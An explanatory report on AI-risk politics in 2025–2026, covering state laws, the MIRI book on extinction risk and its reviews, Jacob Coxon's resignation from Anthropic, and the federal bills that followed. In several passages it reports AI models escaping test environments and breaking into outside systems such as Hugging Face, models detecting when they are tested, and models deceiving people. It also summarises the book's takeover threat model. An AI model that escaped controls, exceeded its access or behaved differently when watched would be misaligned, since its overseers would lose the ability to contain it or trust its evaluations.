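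A president cannot repeal a state law, however, and the states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027. The clearest retreat was in Colorado, which replaced a broader 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled.

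Congress is the more serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a federal statute can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden them for three years. Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would set national rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and bar states from adding obligations for developers in those areas, the main subjects of both state laws. A Senate draft went further on both preemption and regulation. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that it would override state laws but also let the federal government block a dangerous model, a power that neither state has.

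Eleven AI bills passed House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won the House in November. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum that states can exceed (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Even under that version, deciding when a state law is "more protective" than the federal one could take years of litigation.

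California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes. New York opened its registration site on 10 November 2026, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), which would bring back one of the duties that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

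## The bestseller "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", September 2025

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI in a magazine article, which drew laughter in the White House press room. He made the same case with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. Like the open letters of 2023, the book was a bid for attention, but MIRI spent about eighteen months preparing it.

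The book sets out the usual argument for extinction risk in more detail. Engineers do not write a modern AI model line by line. They train it on huge amounts of data, which produces billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read or correct directly. Training for competence tends to favour systems that pursue goals, and the authors think those goals will almost certainly differ from the ones the makers intended. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals, even if it hated no one. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who could switch the system off. The authors compare this to playing chess against a strong program, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

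Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere, perhaps with exceptions for narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to MIRI (2025), its staff published a draft treaty on the book's website to coincide with the release. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which gave ministers nothing to enact, the book came with a specific proposal. But the proposal needed several governments to agree, so a sympathetic member of Congress could not simply introduce it as a bill.

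### A planned peak

In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (May 2025), Soares announced the book as MIRI's "big push to get the world onto a different track". He thought many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and he hoped a prominent book would make it easier for them to speak.

Soares wanted the book on the bestseller lists and was open about how to get it there. Preorders count towards first-week sales, which decide where a new book ranks. They also influence how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. The publisher had told the authors that 10,000 preorders would give them a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal. Soares therefore asked supporters to order before the print runs in mid-June and mid-July.

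According to MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who preordered the book could attend two online events with the authors. In August, MIRI employee peterbarnett (2025) wrote in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book was more accessible than Yudkowsky's other writing, which some people find arrogant. Preorders had reportedly reached about 5,000 by one question session, half the lower target.

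MIRI also collected endorsements from well outside its usual circle. Several came from former national security officials, including Suzanne Spaulding, once an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security; Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general; and Jon Wolfsthal and Fiona Hill, who had both worked at the National Security Council. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also endorsed the book.

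Some of these endorsements were fairly cautious. Spaulding said the issue "merits – really demands – our attention". Yoshua Bengio called the scenario thought-provoking and said exploring it helped to surface critical risks. Neither said the title was true. Hill went further and described the book as a plea to step back from self-annihilation. As with the pause letter, an endorsement did not necessarily mean agreement with the central claim.

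MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* told supporters that the first week mattered a lot and suggested buying copies as Christmas presents. By then, *The New York Times* had profiled Yudkowsky, *The Atlantic* had printed an excerpt, and Soares had appeared on Bannon's podcast. Interviews with the BBC, ABC and the podcaster Ezra Klein followed.

### Sales and rankings

The book entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October at number 8, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Best Sellers* (2025), and ranked number 7 for print and e-books combined, according to a forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. On Apple Books it reached number 8 in nonfiction, and number 2 in Britain, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2026) later thanked supporters and said the book might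 never have become a *Times* bestseller without them.

A week later the book had dropped out of the hardcover top 15, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). Part of the reason was competition from Kamala Harris's campaign memoir and several other new books that arrived that week, but the preorder campaign probably mattered more. It moved a whole summer's purchases into the first week's count, which made that week look stronger and the second look weaker than they otherwise would have.

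Neither the authors nor the publisher seems to have released a sales total. Publishers Weekly (2025), which used bookshop data, did not include the book in its hardcover nonfiction top ten for launch week. Five of those ten were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the *Times* ranks on a separate list, so the two rankings don't conflict. Publishers Weekly's figures from a week later imply that the actor Matthew McConaughey's book, first on the *Times* list, sold about 37,000 hardcovers in its opening week. Yudkowsky and Soares must have sold fewer, probably a lot fewer. MIRI says the authors' interviews have had millions of views, so most people who came across the argument that autumn probably did so through a video or podcast.

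The book still got some attention after leaving the list. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Booklist, a magazine for librarians, named it among the best books of 2025, according to its catalogue page on the library app Libby (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). By the end of June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year (MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)). The bookseller The Nile listed the British paperback for release on 17 September 2026 (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026)).

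### What reviewers thought

Reviews appeared from late August to late October. MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarised, and some were, but quite a few reviewers were somewhere in the middle.

| Reviewer | Outlet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| David Shariatmadari | *The Guardian* | Clear, though its conclusions are hard to swallow; anyone who cares about the future should read it |
| Tom Whipple | *The Times* | Credible and disturbing; hopes the authors are wrong |
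| Paul Wood | *The Spectator* | An important book, to consider while there is still time |
| Steven Levy | *Wired* | The scenarios seem too bizarre to be true, but cannot be sure they are wrong |
| Ian Leslie | *The Observer* | Great fun; unconvinced that superintelligence is near or would probably kill everyone |
| Gary Marcus | *Times Literary Supplement* | The situation is worrying, but much less so than the authors think; deeply flawed |
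| Jacob Aron | *New Scientist* | Very readable, but the argument is fatally flawed; effort should go to problems like climate change |
| Adam Becker | *The Atlantic* | The authors are earnest but wrong, and have no scientific case |
| Stephen Marche | *The New York Times* | Resembles a Scientology manual |
| Gareth Watkins | *New Statesman* | Not a serious book |

Marcus, an AI expert who had defended the EU's AI Act during the OpenAI crisis, agreed with much of the book. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus accepts that rogue AI is a real possibility, that nobody knows how to make such systems behave as people want, and that governments should be more concerned. But he disputed the book's certainty. He doubted that any AI smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them, since existing systems have shown no malice, and thought people might win a fight. He also objected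 that the book's disaster story depends on a series of unlikely events, which makes the whole sequence very unlikely.

Mowshowitz replied that the authors expect AI to be indifferent rather than malicious, and that an AI capable of planning would have other routes if one failed. The second reply is good because a story has to pick one path, and that path is much less likely than reaching the same end by any path. But it doesn't make the end nearly certain, and Mowshowitz, who had strongly recommended the book, also thought the authors overconfident.

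The forecaster Peter Wildeford similarly found the central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting down AI development, but called the book "a much-needed missing piece". Another blogger put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, which is far below the authors' estimate but far above what people accept from any other industry.

Some sympathetic readers liked the book's explanation of the risk but rejected its proposals. Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways to control untrustworthy AI, called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third, which sets out what to do. Another reader thought the demands unreasonable and argued that people who truly fear an apocalypse should compromise on whatever is politically possible. Mowshowitz answered that compromise makes sense only if the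 smaller measures would help, and the authors think they would barely matter. The disagreement was a serious problem for the campaign because people who might have lobbied alongside MIRI wanted different policies.

The most thorough rejection came in an academic paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), in which El Louadi argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed an AI with autonomous strategic awareness or a tendency to improve itself, and that catastrophic failures were becoming rarer. These technical claims look weaker now, because AI systems from several companies escaped their controls in 2026. The point about concentrated power doesn't depend on them, and a person could consistently worry about both concentrated power and extinction.

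### Collier's criticism and MIRI's reply

Clara Collier reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Her review, *More Was Possible*, was awkward for MIRI because she also worries about superintelligent AI. She found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and thought both authors had failed to change their minds as the evidence changed.

The main criticism concerned an old part of MIRI's case, the intelligence explosion, in which AI gets good enough at AI research to improve itself, then improves itself faster, until one system far exceeds all of humanity. Collier argued that the authors need something like this to support their claim, which Yudkowsky also made in his 2023 article, that humanity gets only one try. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. Yet the authors give the intelligence explosion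 two sentences in their introduction and never defend it.

Collier also thought Yudkowsky and Soares used evidence selectively. They expect AI to have alien goals partly because companies train it rather than design it, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand. Today's models learn from human writing, and their failures have often been recognisably human. The book's example is Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a journalist to leave his marriage. Collier pointed out that such behaviour had since become vanishingly rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users.

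These details mattered to Collier because the case for strict limits on chips depends on them. That case assumes a single, sudden superintelligence that nobody can monitor or counter. People who expect slower progress and several competing systems have reason to prefer other measures.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong with *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argued that the authors deliberately wrote their disaster story around an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has taken over, to show that their case did not need an intelligence explosion. They also allow for thousands of superhuman systems rather than one. Harms defended the claim that humanity gets only one try by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid. Earlier spaceflight would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. He agreed that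 slow progress would help and that studying current systems was worthwhile. He also argued that the chip limit would hardly wreck the economy, because it would affect only people with over $200,000 of specialised hardware.

In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that the review had inaccurately used the most extreme version of the intelligence explosion idea, but maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AI with general human-level ability differs radically from earlier systems.

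Harms was right about what Yudkowsky and Soares had written, but Collier's remaining objection is still strong. Even with only one try, the chance of success depends on how much people have learned beforehand, and so on how closely the dangerous system resembles earlier ones. Harms called that resemblance "a hard call". If so, it is difficult to see how Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain that the attempt would fail. Harms's position supports the book's title less well than it supports great caution, which most of the middling reviewers also wanted.

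### Congress and the October statement

Three political events in the months after publication may have resulted from the book. The clearest link is to Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and recommended it, saying that the title told it all. In late February Sherman announced a bill on keeping AI controllable, and MIRI reports that the full announcement mentions the book.

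Sherman's concern about AI predated the book, however. In a 2007 speech he had described engineered intelligence as potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Some advocates learned of this only after the January hearing and regretted not having found him earlier. In June 2026, Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to control the ability of AI to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or goals of its own. The statement was a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and has no legal force, and it didn't mention the book. The book seems to have given Sherman a useful prop and a new reason to raise his concern again.

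The second event was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, which would examine loss of control among other dangers. The bill appeared thirteen days after the book, but there is no documented link between them. The two senators had held hearings on AI since the spring of 2023 and had proposed licences for advanced models that September. Their bill was very likely in preparation before the book was published, and California's legislators had also finished SB 53 by then.

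The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. Its signers, who included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak and Bannon, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement doesn't cite the book, but Bengio, Bannon and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had all endorsed it. Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade. The book's publicity may have made it easier to ask people to sign, though the institute had already been organising such letters for a decade.

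When MIRI reviewed the year in December, it did not list the statement or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill among the book's results, although it was asking for donations and had good reason to claim credit. None of this quickly produced a law. In February 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, listed one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images posted without consent, which President Trump had signed four months before the book came out.

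In early 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligence, and a two-minute clip of the meeting spread widely on X. On 30 April, seven months after the book reached the bestseller list, Sanders hosted an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and said that the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill, which has not become law, would let courts dissolve offending companies, allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. No other legislation has come as close to what Yudkowsky and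 Soares want. Their contact with Sanders is on record, but his office justified the bill by pointing to recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission. Yudkowsky and Soares may have helped Sanders decide what to ask for, while the incidents gave him the occasion to announce it.

### How MIRI judged the result

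In December 2025, MIRI said the book had made a "pretty significant splash", but that media coverage was not the goal and it was too early to assess the impact with confidence. Its staff had noticed that mainstream articles about the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that strangers took the subject more seriously. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had told them that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

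Most of this evidence is hard to check. MIRI gave no count of articles, and members of Congress are often polite to visitors whether or not they agree with them. MIRI also mentioned a survey of views before and after Soares's talk at Harvard, but people who go to such a talk are already interested. Commenters on MIRI's fundraising appeal asked which past projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. An employee replied that the book felt like a clear success but gave no measure of it. Others questioned whether an organisation led by Yudkowsky could persuade people who disagreed with him, given how its staff had treated critics.

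MIRI also reported that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, in a year when the organisation expected to spend about $7.1 million. Its fundraiser raised just over $1.8 million, plus a matching grant, well short of its $6 million target. Donors may have had other reasons for holding back, but they did not treat the bestseller as proof that the strategy worked.

MIRI expanded its communications team from five people to thirteen by March 2026, and in June it introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who were not thinking about extinction would then listen to its views on the long-term risks. It seems to accept that a message solely about extinction has a limited audience, even after a bestseller.

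In the autumn of 2026, a year after the book came out, MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun". As background, it cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

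## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with no campaign behind him, reached a far larger audience with a post on X than MIRI had with its bestseller, published a year earlier after a year and a half of preparation. Within three days of the post, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action on AI. In mid-November the main federal bills were still proposals, and lawmakers had started most of them before the post.

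### What Coxon wrote

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

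Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon's point was about competition, which anyone who has worked for a company can understand, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had asked readers to follow an argument about how training produces alien goals.

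Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He disclosed no wrongdoing, although the headline called him a whistleblower. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

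Three Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

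Hubinger's figure was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and Amodei a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the American institute, to its board. He wrote that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without better alignment methods, and that most people could then die.

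### A hundred million views

The post had over 115 million views by Wednesday evening, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported 142 million the next day. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but views on X overstate the number of readers.

The same weakness affects every post on X, so a comparison with earlier resignations is still useful. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's post had more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's in roughly the same time. Changes in X's ranking system might explain a doubling, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

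Better-known people had also given similar warnings. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at the leading AI companies signed an open letter, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They wanted the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. Together the signers had far more authority than Coxon, but Lichtenberg counts the letter among the warnings that did not have a comparable effect.

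### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger about data centres. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Three trackers found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

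On this account, people who already distrusted AI companies over their electricity bills were ready to believe an employee who called the companies reckless. The dates fit, since Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon seven months later. But the July letter also came after opinion had turned, so the backlash can't be the whole explanation. People who object to a noisy data center nearby also don't necessarily worry about extinction.

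Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. He replied within a day, while the post was still spreading, so his effect on the view count can't be separated from the post's own. His effect on the story is clearer, because journalists could now quote the person in charge of the work at the same company. Many more insiders backed the July letter, but they asked for tools to pace development, while Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The plain wording may have mattered as much as his role. The Center for AI Safety chose the word "extinction" in 2023 for a similar reason.

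Events over the summer probably helped too. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days before Coxon's post, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) said that such behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all". Unlike the swings in attention that Downs described, this one followed a real change, because AI systems had recently done some of what Coxon was warning about.

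The least flattering explanation is an availability cascade, a process described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge a claim partly by how easily they can recall hearing it, so each repetition makes the claim seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat it. Lichtenberg adds the related idea of an information cascade, in which people see that many others have accepted a claim and reasonably stop relying on their own judgement. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start either process.

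A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. The idea also explains why a post with little new in it could do so much better than earlier ones. But almost any popular post fits the description after the fact, and nobody could have used it to predict that Coxon would succeed where Sharma had not. Most likely, the backlash and the escapes had prepared the audience, and Hubinger's reply and some luck then made the post spread widely.

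### Two weeks in Congress

Congress was still away from Washington when Coxon posted, so lawmakers first responded online. On Wednesday 9 September Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and repeated that he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to convene a special session on AI.

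OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on the same day that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. He was describing what Kingdon called a policy window, whether or not he had Kingdon in mind. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to choose meaningful action over "policy perfection."

On Thursday, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold's sources thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. LaCasse (2026), summarizing the report for IAPP, described the bill as motivated largely by Coxon's resignation. But Gold called it "in-the-works", and AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft two days after the post. The senators must have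 started earlier, though Coxon could have hurried them. Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which leaves out the loss of control that Coxon feared.

By Friday the mood in the Capitol was frantic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. But the House had only four sitting days left before a six-week recess that would run until after the November elections. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote the following week on a narrow bill about data centres, which had won floor time because of the backlash over electricity. He gave no sign of wanting a broader bill, and the House had set aside no time for the warning about extinction.

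Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had privately pitched the same idea to his party's leaders in case Democrats won the House. Some members disliked it because the panel could take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided. At least one senior Democrat backed the committee despite thinking Coxon was wrong.

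On Sunday 13 September Johnson told CNN that Congress should not smother American innovation. On Monday President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on Tuesday Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill to test advanced models. In their letter, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Coxon's post again prompted the request, but they based their case on the incidents.

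Biden had issued an executive order on AI in 2023, but Trump opposed regulation, so advocates needed Congress to act, and it was about to go into recess.

### Bills that were already waiting

The post revived existing work such as Lieu's proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve records of what went wrong. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. According to Roll Call (2026), fines could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that defied a shutdown order.

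*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cited two recent incidents as the reason for the bill. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commerce Department had also been forced to rely, awkwardly, on an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Five advocacy groups backed the bill, including ControlAI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it a great step but said more work was necessary on extinction risk.

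The table separates what was under way before 8 September from what came after. The bills were all still proposals on 18 November, when *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed most of them.

| Measure | When it began | What it was by the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Proposal; its sponsors asked for a vote on 15 September |
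| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July 2026 | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | 23 July 2026 | Proposal |
| Senate bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Before the post | Proposal, in draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 September | Proposal, unveiled on 23 September |
| Select committee on AI | Public after the post | Idea awaiting a decision by party leaders |
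| Special session on AI | 9 September | Request from one member |
| Governor Newsom's executive order | Mid-September, under an existing law | Decision |

Ten days after Coxon's post, Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. The law had already been enacted, so the order only brought forward work that officials would have done anyway. Congress had dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but federal officials had no comparable law to speed up.

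Advocates did some of this preparation. By its own count, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped voters send over 195,000 messages supporting a ban on superintelligence. In August a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, another of Lieu's supporters, wrote in Fortune (2026) about spending a year working with lawmakers and staff on the federal bills. Advocates had also found allies on the right. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a loose movement of AI sceptics that combines worries about children and chatbots with worries about existential risk.

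In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a campaign to persuade the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation, partly through social media sponsorships. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in a documentary trailer that had 5.8 million views on YouTube. These efforts help explain why Sanders already had a bill to announce, though not why Coxon's post in particular did so well.

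The work was precarious, though, because an organisation could run out of money before a policy window opened. In an undated appeal, Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy existed to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws, told potential donors that the center would close without new funding within 30 days.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, released the text of their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

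Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

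Much would depend on how courts read the bill's definitions. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Most researchers use the word for something well beyond human ability. The precursor traits are broader still, since they include deceiving people, which researchers have already caught existing models doing. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This breadth may not trouble the sponsors, who want to slow the industry down, but it makes the bill harder for cautious supporters to back.

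Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Advocates had split in much the same way over MIRI's treaty a year earlier.

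Sanders unveiled the bill as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington, and urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, as Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever reached superintelligence first would win. Technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, were urging the UN to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), and so were asking for more oversight than Trump would accept.

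AI leaders' warnings did not make them popular with lawmakers or the White House, who were losing patience with them by late October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) called AI leaders a "monumental political liability".

### The response in Britain

Britain had a similar pattern of early work and quick reactions. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI describes briefing more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading a ControlAI campaign for the formal recognition of AI as a national and global security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national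 and global security threat?*).

Within about two days of Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Neither proposal committed the government to anything, whereas in 2023 the prime minister had responded to the extinction statement by announcing a summit. Britain had since set up a permanent institute for testing advanced models, so ministers had less need to announce something new.

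### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Many of them had already said the next Congress should take up AI, so their win could affect the bills more than anything that happened in September. It is much less clear whether the issue of AI helped them win.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties had campaigned. They talked mainly about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, not extinction. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups in favour of AI safety had done well. The safety groups' candidates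 may have won for other reasons in such a good year for Democrats, but their success will probably still make politicians less afraid to oppose the industry.

Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority.

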